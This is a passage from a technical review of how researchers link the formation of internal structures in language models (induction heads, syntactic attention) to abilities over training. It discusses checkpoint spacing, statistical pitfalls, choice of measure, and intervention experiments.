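$$\mathbb{E}[K] \approx r^2 A, \qquad A = \tfrac{1}{2}\operatorname{tr} F$$

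$K$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions, and $F$ is the component's Fisher information matrix, which describes how steeply $K$ rises in each direction. A larger $A$ means the component is more sensitive.

Ji and colleagues used six of the 154 published checkpoints to choose their settings and kept the other 148 for the statistics, so they could not tune the method on the checkpoints that tested it. They also used a block bootstrap to account for the similarity of neighbouring checkpoints. An ordinary bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing data points at random, as if each were independent. Theirs drew blocks of 16 consecutive checkpoints, which keeps neighbours together and usually gives wider, more realistic margins of error. Since 148 checkpoints make only about nine such blocks, the training run contains much less independent evidence than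 its number of checkpoints suggests.

These are the median rank correlations between sensitivity and importance over the 144 components. The adjusted figures allow for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Levels, unadjusted | 0.59 |
| Levels, adjusted | 0.15 |
| Changes between neighbouring checkpoints, adjusted | 0.51 |
| The same, but against the median importance of all components | 0.50 |
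| The same, but against the importance of a random other component | 0.26 |

Most of the correlation between levels disappears after adjustment, as expected if shared trends produced it. The correlation between changes seems much more convincing, and its bootstrap interval lies above zero for 88 per cent of components. A study that relied on this result alone could have reported a robust link for most components.

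The last two rows show why that would have been too generous. Changes in a component's sensitivity correlated almost as strongly with the importance of the typical component as with its own. A randomly chosen other component still gave half the correlation, and this is probably the fairer comparison, since taking the median of 144 curves smooths out the noise in any single curve. Some of the link is specific to the individual component, because its own importance gave a higher correlation than these substitutes in 82 per cent of cases. But much of it is a trend across the whole model, which remained after both remedies. Studies of simultaneous change could routinely compare each structure with a mismatched partner, since this takes little extra work.

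Ji and colleagues found a measure specific to each component. It is how far the predictions move when the component's output grows or shrinks slightly. Changes in this measure had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the component's importance. The high correlation is less surprising than it sounds, because removing a component amounts to shrinking its output to zero.

They also examined components in pairs, which bears more directly on the problem of several structures forming together. Two heads may do the same job, so that removing either has little effect but removing both has a large one. The eight heads in the model's first layer behave like this. Removing all eight together had a far larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Changes in the total of the eight sensitivities followed the sum of their separate effects (0.71) but not the effect of joint removal (0.03).

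Ji and colleagues took 43 pairs of components from the circuit and measured the part of each pair's joint effect that the separate effects could not explain. They compared it over training with a measure of how changing one component alters the model's response to the other. The median partial correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 on three separate batches of input, compared with 0.05 for 43 matched control pairs. The result is repeatable but weak, because a correlation of 0.16 accounts for less than 3 per cent of the variation in ranks. The pairs are also less varied than they might seem, because 28 of the 43 come from the same eight first-layer heads.

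The correlation between a component's sensitivity and its importance over training does not show why either changed. A component could become important because its weights became more tightly constrained, its weights could become more constrained because later layers began to use its output, or a change elsewhere in the model could cause both. The last two explanations are plausible because Ji and colleagues attribute only about a fifth of the change in sensitivity to the component's own weights and the rest to the layers before and after it.

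The link may also depend on the artificial task. In the finished model, the rank correlation of importance with a related measure of sensitivity was 0.64 on the artificial bracket strings but 0.16 on brackets in natural text, for which Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit. All 148 checkpoints come from a single run, so they cannot show whether the same components would change together under another seed.

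## Coarse checkpoints and choices made after seeing the data

Researchers can examine a network only at the training steps where someone saved its weights. If a structure is missing from one checkpoint and present in the next, it formed between them, and studying those two checkpoints more closely will not narrow down when. If an ability also appeared in that interval, researchers cannot tell whether the structure or the ability came first.

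Statisticians call such dates interval-censored. Suppose a structure formed after step $a_1$ and no later than $a_2$, and an ability appeared after $b_1$ and no later than $b_2$. The number of steps by which the ability followed the structure is then somewhere between

$$b_1 - a_2 \quad \text{and} \quad b_2 - a_1$$

When a structure and an ability both emerge in the same 1,000-step interval between checkpoints, the ability could have emerged up to 1,000 steps before or after the structure. Even if it came 600 steps earlier, the two changes would look simultaneous.

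### What Pythia's checkpoints can date

Biderman and colleagues saved each Pythia model at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then at every thousandth step up to 143,000. This makes 154 checkpoints, far more than any other public suite had at the time. But they are sparse in the stretch where many early structures form:

| Saved step | Tokens so far | Steps since the previous save |
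|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.1 billion | 256 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 488 |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 1,000 |

Olsson and colleagues saw their phase change between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which corresponds to about steps 1,190 to 2,380 in Pythia. Pythia has one checkpoint in that range, at step 2,000.

Researchers date several early changes in Pythia to step 1,000, including the appearance of induction heads and the start of the rise in few-shot accuracy. A change that first shows up at that checkpoint happened between steps 512 and 1,000. Some of the agreement among these dates may come from the save schedule, since step 1,000 is the only checkpoint between 512 and 2,000.

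Turning points are harder to date than first appearances, because the true minimum or maximum can fall on either side of the checkpoint where it shows up. Fehlauer and colleagues used only Pythia checkpoints at doubling intervals (steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and so on). They found that divergence turned to convergence at about step 2,000, so the turn could have come anywhere between steps 1,000 and 4,000, a range that includes the end of the warmup.

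Olsson and colleagues' larger models have the same problem. They saved these models at step 32, then at every doubling up to step 131,072, and once or twice more at the end. Step 2,048 came at 2.15 billion tokens and, if the batch size was constant, step 4,096 came at 4.3 billion, so the phase change window also contains only one checkpoint. They saved their small models every 50 steps, which gives about 40 checkpoints within the phase change.

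Public checkpoints sometimes leave out a whole stretch of training. Fehlauer and colleagues tested whether their four phases also occur in MultiBERTs, a set of models that predict hidden words from the text on both sides and differ in their random seeds. The later two phases did appear. The researchers could not check for the first two, which were over by step 256 in Pythia, because the public MultiBERTs checkpoints include nothing between step 0 and step 20,000.

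Other events could fall within that gap. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, trained models of the same type with nearly the same settings. When they suppressed a syntactic structure during training, the loss curve had a break at around step 6,000. The public MultiBERTs checkpoints are too far apart to show a similar break.

### How often unrelated events share an interval

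Olsson and colleagues had 15 checkpoints, and so 14 intervals, for most of their larger models. If two independent events each fall in exactly one interval, and all intervals are equally likely, the chance that both fall in the same interval is 1 in 14, or about 7 per cent.

That would be mildly impressive for a single structure chosen beforehand. But researchers often plot many quantities over training and then write about the ones that move together. If they track 20 unrelated measures, the chance that at least one changes in the same interval as the ability is

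$$1 - \left(\tfrac{13}{14}\right)^{20} \approx 0.77$$

A coincidence with *something* is then the expected result.

The assumption of equal likelihood is doing a lot of work here. Each interval is twice as long as the one before, so it treats the 32 steps after step 32 as no less eventful than the 65,536 steps before the last doubling. If events were equally likely at every step instead, the interval between steps 2,048 and 4,096 would contain only about 1 in 64 of them. Or events might cluster early. Suppose that three early intervals contain 60 per cent of all events, 20 per cent each. These are the chances of a coincidence for an ability that appears in one of those three intervals, which I take to include the one from 2,048 to 4,096:

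| When events happen | One measure | At least one of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely at every step | 2% | 27% |
| Equally likely in every interval | 7% | 77% |
| Clustered in three early intervals | 20% | 99% |

The 60 per cent figure is invented, but some early clustering is realistic because most of the features that Ge and colleagues tracked in Pythia began to form around the same step. If an ability could appear anywhere in the run, clustering raises the two chances less, to about 13 and 80 per cent.

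The 77 per cent figure also holds only if the measures are independent. Twenty attention scores that rise and fall together might be equivalent to only five independent measures, which would lower the figure to 31 per cent.

Olsson and colleagues had described induction heads in an earlier paper and had an account of how copying would improve prediction. They did not pick the heads from a list of twenty candidates, so the left-hand column is fairer to them. Still, a one-in-five chance of coincidence would make any single large model weak evidence, and they call simultaneous change "less surprising and weaker evidence" with only 15 points in time.

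### Choosing the checkpoints and the window

The person who trains a model decides when to save it. Researchers who study it afterwards choose which checkpoints to examine, which part of training to highlight, which measure to plot, and which axis to plot it on. They often make these choices after seeing some results.

Examining every checkpoint takes a lot of compute, so most researchers use a subset. For instance, *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale* (2024) evaluates Pythia at 18 training steps, none of them between 10,000 and 30,000 or between 50,000 and 100,000. The paper lists the steps, so readers can see where it would have missed a brief change.

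Analyzing a subset of checkpoints becomes a problem when the choice of checkpoints depends on the results. Suppose a structure first appears at step 1,000 and an ability first appears at the next checkpoint, step 2,000. If the analysis leaves out step 1,000, both will seem to appear at step 2,000, and readers won't be able to tell from the plot that the structure came first.

Another worry is that Olsson and colleagues used the slope of the in-context learning score to set the edges of the training window they highlight in all their plots. The score therefore rises steeply inside the window by construction. This choice also partly explains why over 75 per cent of final in-context learning is acquired there.

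The induction heads are a better test, since Olsson and colleagues measured them separately and did not use them to place the band. Their appearance in the band is stronger evidence if the band is narrow. If the band covered three of the 14 intervals, an unrelated structure that was equally likely to appear in any interval would appear in the band 21 per cent of the time. A safer procedure would set the band's edges using some runs and then look for the structure in others.

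### Choosing the measure

The best-known dispute over measures concerns model size rather than training time. Researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which small models lack and which appear suddenly in larger ones. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of these jumps in performance come from how researchers score the answers.

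Suppose a model must get all $L$ tokens of an answer right, and gets each right with probability $p$. If the tokens are roughly independent, then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx p^L$$

while the expected number of wrong tokens is $L(1-p)$. Here is what happens to a five-token answer as $p$ rises steadily:

| Probability of each token | Expected wrong tokens | Answers entirely right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
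| 0.6 | 2.0 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 59% |

The number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount each time, but accuracy stays low and then rises sharply. A small test set makes the rise look even sharper, because a test with 100 questions cannot measure accuracy much below 1 per cent, so early progress appears as zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong tokens instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jumps became smooth improvements. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities others had identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two measures. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model ranks the correct option first.

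The argument doesn't depend on model size, so it also applies to plots of accuracy against training steps, where answer length can change the apparent date of an ability as well as the shape of the curve. If researchers date an ability to the step at which accuracy passes 50 per cent, that step comes when $p$ reaches 0.5 for a one-token answer, 0.87 for a five-token answer and 0.97 for a twenty-token answer. The same gradual improvement could therefore have three quite different dates, and someone trying to match the ability to the formation of a structure could pick the answer length that makes the dates agree.

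Critics have objected to how Schaeffer and colleagues decide what counts as a jump. They use a score that divides the total improvement by the typical difference between neighbouring models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 per cent. The result is 8.5, below the threshold for emergence, although the last model is far ahead of the others. That seems a fair criticism of the threshold. But with only four models, we can't tell whether performance jumps or climbs smoothly between the third and the fourth. Sparse checkpoints create the same difficulty.

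Some transitions still appear when the measure is changed. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) evaluates intermediate checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, using accuracy and two continuous measures, one of which is the probability of the correct answer. All three improve markedly once the training loss falls below a certain level. Chen and colleagues also report that the abrupt changes in their syntax study remain under continuous measures.

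*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares models trained on addition from different random seeds, using a continuous score: the highest loss on any token of the answer. The scores still fall into separate clusters across seeds, so a threshold cannot be the only reason that some runs seem to have the ability and others don't.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) instead relies on several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, that change abruptly at the same point in training. This answers the complaint about thresholds well, but it is weaker evidence about mechanisms, because measures of a single model's behaviour are likely to change together whatever the cause.

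Barez and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all, and that it remains unclear which of the others reflect a real change of mechanism. I think that is about right. The threshold problem hardly arises for the in-context learning score, which has no cut-off. But the choice of measure still matters, because this score mainly tracks copying, and plotting it instead of few-shot accuracy makes researchers more likely to find a match with induction heads.

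The choice of measure also affects what researchers call a phase change. Biderman and colleagues use "phase change" for the link between accuracy and term frequency that appears late in Pythia's training. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the training of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model as a phase transition in the geometry of its internal representations. Both differ from the event that Olsson and colleagues described.

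### Jumps hidden in a smooth average

A measure can also hide real jumps. If a model acquires hundreds of small skills, each suddenly but at a different time, the average loss over all text will fall smoothly. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) that this happens throughout training and that the visible drops are only the ones too large to average out.

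To look for the hidden ones, they split up the loss in two ways. They follow each token of the test data separately, and they also separate the effects of movement along different directions in the space of weights. For a token $x$ and a direction $b$, the change in loss between two successive measurements is approximately

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b, \theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle$$

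which is the slope of the loss along $b$ times the distance the weights moved along $b$. (They add a correction for curvature.) Adding these changes up over training gives one curve for every combination of token and direction. They then group tokens whose curves have similar shapes, on the assumption that such tokens depend on the same skill.

Kangaslahti and colleagues' main test was a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. This requires carrying, as when 7 + 5 adds 1 to the next column. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, they recovered the position of the digit but not carrying. At most 51 per cent of the tokens in any group involved a carry. When they grouped tokens by the split-up loss instead, the proportion reached 97 per cent in the best group.

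They also counted groups with a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had flattened out. None of the groups based on ordinary loss had one, compared with 35.5 per cent of the groups based on the split-up loss. A language model trained on Wikipedia gave similar results, with groups for grammatical patterns such as "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause.

The 35.5 per cent needs some care, because of how they date a breakthrough. They use a rule from Chen and colleagues, which takes the step where the slope of a curve $f$ increases most:

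$$\text{break}(f,\Delta) = \arg\max_t \; \big[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\big] - \big[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\big]$$

This rule always returns a step, even for a curve with no sudden change, because every curve has a point where it bends most. The count therefore includes any group whose sharpest bend came late on average, however gentle that bend was. Kangaslahti and colleagues also show individual curves that change suddenly, so the effect is probably real, but I wouldn't use the percentage to measure how common it is.

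The rule can also put events in a misleading order. For example, two scores might both rise along S-shaped curves and be halfway up at step 2,000, but one takes about 440 steps to climb from 10 to 90 per cent and the other about 2,200. With a small $\Delta$, the rule dates the fast one to about step 1,870 and the slow one to about step 1,340. A structure that forms slowly would seem to precede an ability that develops fast, even though both reach their midpoint at the same step.

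If hidden jumps are common, simultaneous change is weaker evidence that a structure and an improvement are linked. Almost whenever a structure forms, some sudden improvement will occur around the same time, and a researcher who searches enough groups of tokens will find it. Finding the jumps also takes very frequent measurements. Kangaslahti and colleagues recorded the loss every 20 steps and warn that sparser checkpoints, which larger models may require, would weaken the signal.

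### Choosing the axis

Researchers often plot training time on a logarithmic axis, on which each doubling takes up the same width. This makes early training visible, but it can also make a gradual process look abrupt. Suppose an ability improves with steadily diminishing returns:

$$f(t) = 1 - e^{-t/\tau}$$

On a linear axis, this curve is steepest at the first step and flattens from then on, with no transition. On a logarithmic axis, the same curve looks S-shaped, starting flat, rising steeply around $t = \tau$, and then leveling off.

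Olsson and colleagues used a logarithmic axis for most plots of their larger models. A curve of the kind above can make at most a quarter of its total gain within any one doubling of training time. But over 75 per cent of the in-context learning score formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is one doubling. The axis alone can't account for a rise that steep, and the small models show a similar jump on a linear axis.

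Another check is to plot the results against something other than training time. Chen and colleagues still saw their transitions when they plotted against the overall size of the weights, which makes it less likely that the changes only seem sudden because the weights were changing quickly.

### A dip that sparse checkpoints could miss

The early period in which Pythia models prefer the wrong name shows how much can change between two saved checkpoints. Dahiya and Blondin (October 2026) found that accuracy was lowest at step 2,000 in the 160- and 410-million-parameter models and at step 1,000 in the one-billion-parameter model. All three recovered soon afterwards.

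A researcher with checkpoints only every 10,000 steps would see accuracy near one half at the start and well above it later, and would probably describe an ordinary improvement. The average loss would not reveal anything unusual either. In the smallest of the three models, it fell at every checkpoint in this period, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000.

In Pythia's 160-million-parameter model, the head that later suppresses the repeated name went from almost ignoring that name's second mention at step 2,000 to giving it 85 per cent of its attention at step 3,000. Accuracy began to recover in the same interval, so even Pythia's published checkpoints can't show whether the head strengthened first. Dahiya and Blondin also analysed a separately trained model of this size with a checkpoint every 50 steps, and its accuracy was lowest at step 2,850. They list the 1,000-step spacing of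 the released models as a limitation.

Picking the worst checkpoint tends to exaggerate the dip, because the lowest of several noisy measurements is usually low partly by chance. Dahiya and Blondin therefore chose the checkpoint using one set of names and measured accuracy using another. The same checkpoint was worst on both sets. Accuracy there was still only 34.2 per cent with new names and new sentence templates.

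The reported measure, accuracy in a forced choice between two names, makes the mistake look more confident than it was. At the low point, the model gave the wrong name a probability of 2.4 per cent on average and the right one 1.2 per cent, and it usually ranked a dozen or more other tokens above both. The measure turns this slight preference into a large error. But the dip is real, because the average difference between the two names' scores, which has no threshold, was also negative.

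### Better dates and fixed rules

Saving more checkpoints would help, and so would spacing them differently. If a training run saved a checkpoint at step 100 and then each time the step number had grown by 5 per cent since the last save, it would reach step 143,000 with about 150 checkpoints, roughly as many as Pythia has. The stretch from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens would then contain 14 checkpoints instead of one. However, the last checkpoints would be nearly 7,000 steps apart, which could hide brief changes late in training.

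Researchers can sometimes retrain a short stretch of an existing model's run from a checkpoint, saving more frequently. Repeating steps 1,000 to 3,000 of a Pythia run takes 1.4 per cent of the original computation. They need the same data order and, ideally, the optimizer's saved state. Without that state, Adam must rebuild its running averages of recent gradients, which could disturb the changes the researchers want to date.

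Reporting intervals takes no extra work. "Between steps 512 and 1,000" is more accurate than "at step 1,000", and it lets readers see whether the order of two events is known. If a structure first appears in the checkpoint at step 1,000 and an ability in the next one, at step 2,000, the structure came first, but the gap could be from almost nothing to nearly 1,500 steps.

A change-point test can then show whether an abrupt change occurred at all. Chen and colleagues' rule finds the sharpest bend, and the test checks whether that bend is sharper than a smooth, noisy curve would produce. One way to run the test is to fit the data with a smooth curve and with a curve that can break, then record how much the break improves the fit at its best location. The researcher repeats this on simulated data without a break and compares the improvements.

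The simulated search must also cover every possible break location. With 15 checkpoints there are 13 such locations, and running an independent test at each with a 5 per cent error rate would give a 49 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. Simulating the full search corrects for this, but with so few checkpoints the test will detect only a very large break.

Researchers can deal with the four choices directly by writing down, before they look at the results, the checkpoints, the measure and its threshold, the axis, and how close in time two events must be to count as simultaneous. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* did part of this by stating beforehand which order of events would count against its hypothesis. Dahiya and Blondin did something similar within a study by settling on their set of attention heads before testing them on new prompts. Ji and colleagues used separate checkpoints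 to choose settings, which serves the same purpose.

Fresh seeds give a stronger check. Suppose a researcher tracks 20 measures on one run and picks the one that best matches an ability. If that match came only from searching, and the dates of unrelated events varied freely between runs, the measure would match again in both of two new runs only about once in 200 times, using the 14 equal intervals from before.

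But new seeds can't separate early changes whose timing barely varies between runs, a problem van der Wal and colleagues ran into with Pythia. To separate those changes, researchers have to alter the training so that one of them happens earlier or later.

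## Experiments that change training to test the link

Researchers can test whether a common cause produces both the structure and the ability by altering training so that the structure forms earlier, later or not at all, then checking what happens to the ability. Observing more ordinary training runs cannot rule out a common cause.

Statisticians distinguish two probabilities here. $P(A \mid S)$ is the chance of finding the ability $A$ in a network that happens to have the structure $S$, and researchers can estimate it by watching training. $P(A \mid \text{do}(S))$ is the chance of finding the ability when someone has forced the structure to form. If a common cause produces both, the first probability can be high even though forcing the structure makes no difference. The rival explanations therefore predict different results:

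| Explanation | If researchers block the structure | If they make it form early |
|---|---|---|
| The structure produces the ability | The ability comes late or not at all | The ability comes early |
| A common cause produces both | The ability comes at the usual time | The ability comes at the usual time |
| The ability leads training to build the structure | The ability comes at the usual time | The ability comes at the usual time |

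These predictions assume that the intervention changes nothing except the structure, which is rarely true. As a first approximation, the change in the ability is

$$\Delta A = \beta\,\Delta S + \delta$$

where $\Delta S$ is the change in the structure, $\beta$ is the structure's effect on the ability, and $\delta$ is everything else the intervention did to the ability. Researchers can measure $\Delta A$ and $\Delta S$, but they need $\delta$ to work out $\beta$. Most of the objections to the experiments below are about $\delta$.

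### A shortcut for induction heads

The altered architecture that made the phase change come earlier is an intervention of this kind. Olsson and colleagues call it "smeared keys". A head's attention weights depend on how well a vector from the current position, the query, matches a vector from each earlier position, the key. In an ordinary transformer, the first layer computes each key from the token at that position alone. Olsson and colleagues mixed in the key from the position before:

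$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $k_j$ is the ordinary key at position $j$, and $\alpha$ is a number that training adjusts separately for each head. The function $\sigma$ converts $\alpha$ to a fraction between 0 and 1. The head works normally when this fraction is close to 1, but as it approaches 0, each position's key is replaced by its predecessor's. In "plum seven harbour plum", the position holding "seven" then has the key for "plum", so a single head at the second "plum" can find "seven" without relying on an earlier layer.

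In-context learning appeared in one-layer models with smeared keys and came earlier than usual in two-layer ones. This is good evidence that ordinary one-layer models didn't develop it because they lacked information about the preceding token. The experiment also adds to the original observation because Olsson and colleagues predicted the direction of the effect before they changed the models.

However, smeared keys can help with more than induction. Suppose the current token is "said" and a surname is likely to come next. A head with smeared keys could attend to every token that followed "Mr" earlier in the text and raise the probability of those names. That would improve the in-context learning score, but it isn't induction, because "said" need not have occurred before. Like induction, it is something an ordinary one-layer model cannot do. Smeared keys can also replace a previous-token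 head, which frees the first layer's heads for other uses. Some of the improvement may therefore belong to $\delta$.

Olsson and colleagues also removed heads from trained models, over 50,000 times in all. In one version, they ran the model normally and saved its attention weights, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the later heads reusing their saved attention weights. The resulting loss of performance comes from what the head itself adds to the prediction, not from changes in where later heads attend.

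Removing these heads greatly reduced in-context learning in small attention-only models. Unlike the smeared-key experiment, these removals test ordinary models and target particular heads, but they cannot show whether the network could have learned to do in-context learning without those heads.

### Syntactic attention in BERT

Some attention heads in BERT, the hidden-word model that the MultiBERTs runs reproduce, specialize in grammatical relations. One might link adjectives to the nouns they describe, and another verbs to their objects. Chen and colleagues asked whether BERT needs this syntactic attention structure to learn grammar.

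To measure the structure, they find the word that shares the strongest attention, in either direction, with each word in a sentence. They use whichever head works best for each grammatical relation, and count how often the result matches a standard grammatical analysis. They measure grammatical ability with BLiMP, a test of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence, such as "These patients do respect themselves", a higher probability than the incorrect one, "These patients do respect himself", so guessing would score 50 per cent.

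Across the 25 finished MultiBERTs models, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar. (The paper reports $R^2$ values of −317 for grammar and −2,821 for the loss. An ordinary fitted line cannot produce these values, so they are best ignored.) By Saphra's classification, this comparison is correlational evidence about finished models, and it counts against the importance of syntactic attention.

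Near step 20,000 of training, syntactic attention rose abruptly and the loss began to fall steeply. Grammatical ability improved abruptly soon afterwards, while the loss was still falling. The order was the same in all three of Chen and colleagues' own runs. Warmup had ended at step 10,000 and the learning rate was declining steadily, so no scheduled change happened near step 20,000.

They then retrained the model with an extra term in the loss:

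$$L(x) = L_{\text{MLM}}(x) + \lambda \sum_{i} \sum_{x_j \in D(x_i)} \gamma(x_i, x_j)$$

$L_{\text{MLM}}$ is the ordinary loss on hidden words, $D(x_i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on the word $x_i$, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention between the two words in any head. A positive $\lambda$ penalizes syntactic attention and a negative one rewards it. These are the averages over three seeds:

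| Training | Loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Structure promoted | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Structure suppressed | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing the structure throughout training made the models worse at grammar. General damage to the models probably doesn't explain this, because models with the structure promoted had a much higher loss and still did as well on grammar as ordinary ones. Chen and colleagues also report that when they changed when the structure formed, grammatical ability still appeared after it. A common cause of both would not explain this unless the intervention shifted that cause too.

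They conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, which is too strong. The suppressed models kept about 70% of the ordinary models' advantage over guessing at step 100,000, and about half at step 300,000. With only three runs of each kind, the gaps between the suppressed and ordinary models are also only about two standard errors wide. The results support the weaker claim that the structure helps BERT learn a good part of what BLiMP tests.

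The experiment also suggests why the 25 finished models showed no correlation. When Chen and colleagues promoted the structure, grammatical ability jumped before syntactic attention plateaued. They infer that a model may need only a certain amount of syntactic attention. If all 25 models had more than enough, differences in the amount would not affect their grammatical ability.

Penalizing attention between grammatically related words also discourages attention to nearby words, because related words are often close together. In the suppressed models, the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. Poor use of nearby words could hurt grammar even if attention between grammatically related words didn't matter. A useful control would penalize attention between words that are equally close but grammatically unrelated. Chen and colleagues accept that their intervention may have changed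 something closely associated with syntactic attention, though they think it was targeted enough for their conclusion to hold.

Suppression also changed what else the models learned, so the suppressed run differed from an ordinary run in more than its missing syntactic attention. For a while, it had a lower loss than the ordinary run. Chen and colleagues attribute the early break in the suppressed models' loss, at about step 6,000, to an alternative strategy that relies more on distant words. When they lifted the penalty at step 3,000, before this break, syntactic attention formed sooner than usual and rose further. When they kept the penalty much longer, the abrupt rise never happened. Lifting it during the break produced the worst models.

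### Holding parts of a circuit fixed

A penalty acts on a structure indirectly, through the loss. Singh and colleagues instead fixed the activity of chosen parts of a network throughout training, a direct intervention they call clamping. The idea comes from optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to switch particular neurons on and off with light.

The network was a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads in each layer and no MLP layers. Each input had two pictures of handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a third picture that matched one of the first two. The network had to give the matching picture's label. There were 50 characters and five labels. The labels were reassigned at random for every input, so the network could not memorize which label went with which character and had to look back through the input for it, as an induction head does.

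At first the network learned only to choose one of the two labels in its input, which made it right half the time. After a long plateau, the loss dropped abruptly, accuracy reached 99.99 per cent, and induction heads formed. The learning rate was constant, so neither warmup nor decay can explain the jump. So induction heads do not always need warmup to form, although Qu and Liu's language model did not form them without it.

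Singh and colleagues suspected that the drop was abrupt because several parts had to develop together. A stripped-down version of their model shows why that might be. Suppose the output is the product of three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the target is 1. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2$, and gradient descent changes $a$ at the rate

$$\frac{da}{dt} = bc\,(1 - abc)$$

If all three numbers start at 0.01, each grows at a rate of only 0.0001, because changing one barely affects the loss while the other two are tiny. All three grow slowly until they are large enough to speed each other up, and then the loss falls quickly. But if someone fixes $b$ and $c$ at 1 from the start, $a$ grows at a rate of $1 - a$. This is almost 10,000 times faster at first, and $a$ approaches its target smoothly, with no plateau.

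They applied this reasoning to the real network, using a single induction head in the second layer. In each run they gave it perfect activity for some steps of the computation and left it to learn the rest:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | How the loss fell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Long plateau, then an abrupt drop |
| Attention to the previous position in one first-layer head | Everything else | Much the same |
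| All of the first layer's work | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a drop lasting just over a third as long |
| The first layer's work and matching | Copying | Smoothly |
| Copying | The first layer's work and matching | Short plateau, then a drop lasting a quarter as long |
| The first layer's work and copying | Matching | Almost smoothly |

They conclude that three interacting parts produce the abrupt change: one records the preceding picture, one matches the current picture to that record, and one copies the label to the output. Earlier accounts had mostly treated copying as easy. None of these runs left only the first layer to learn, so the claim that it also develops smoothly is an inference.

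Changing the data provided a further test. With more characters to tell apart, matching took longer to learn but copying did not, while with more labels, only copying took much longer. Both changes delayed the abrupt drop in the full network, so someone watching only that network could not have told whether matching or copying was responsible.

Clamping also revealed a dependency between parts of the mechanism that saved checkpoints had not shown. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from an ordinary run and tested how well each could copy when given perfect matching. Copying improved abruptly across these checkpoints, but it improved smoothly when perfect matching was available throughout training. In the ordinary run, copying was not useful until the other parts had developed, so the model did not learn it earlier. Parts of one mechanism can therefore appear together because each makes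 the others worth learning, and there may be no good answer to which of them produced the ability.

The same network shows how easily removal tests can mislead. Removing any one second-layer head from the finished network made almost no difference, except that removing the strongest lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point. Yet the strongest head achieved 98 per cent accuracy with all the others switched off, and the others together did about as well without it, so a small drop doesn't show that a head is unimportant. The method of removal also affects the result. When Singh and colleagues removed three previous-token heads but kept the second layer's attention weights fixed, accuracy stayed at 99.85 per cent. When they let those weights change, it fell to 69.87 per cent.

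They also trained the network with only one of its eight second-layer heads switched on, repeating this for each head. Every head learned the task by itself, though more slowly than all eight together. The network could therefore learn without any particular one of these heads, including the one it relied on most in an ordinary run.

Clamping has side effects too. Doing the first layer's work for the network made the task easier, because it kept apart two kinds of information that the network normally has to untangle. When Singh and colleagues forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous position, learning slowed severely, probably because some of those heads normally help with copying. The larger limitation is that researchers must know what perfect activity looks like before they can supply it. They can work this out for matching and copying in a small network, but not for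 most abilities of a language model.

### Removing the reward for copying

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, the study whose models had no phase change, intervened on the training signal of much larger models. Its method is called HAPAX, after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. Training leaves out the loss at every position where the token completes a pair that has already appeared:

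$$\mathcal{M} = \{\, j : (x_{i-1}, x_i) = (x_{j-1}, x_j) \text{ for some } i < j \,\}$$

In "plum seven harbour plum seven", the last "seven" does not count because "plum seven" occurred earlier. The second "plum" does count because "harbour plum" did not. The model still reads all of the text, but training does not reward it for predicting the second word of a repeated pair.

The researchers trained two one-billion-parameter models with Pythia's settings for 19,900 steps, one normally and one with this mask. The mask covered 31.7 per cent of the 41.7 billion training tokens. They tested copying by having each model continue a repeated sequence of random tokens. By the end of training, the masked model's accuracy was 66 per cent below the ordinary model's.

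Losing almost a third of the training signal might itself weaken a model, so the researchers trained a third model with the same number of positions masked at random. At step 5,000, the ordinary model copied correctly 93.7 per cent of the time, the randomly masked model 93.5 per cent, and the HAPAX model 13.3 per cent. The choice of masked positions therefore caused the loss of copying. This control is one of the study's best features because it directly estimates a plausible part of $\delta$. It ran for only 5,000 steps, so it cannot rule out an effect of the reduced signal later in training.

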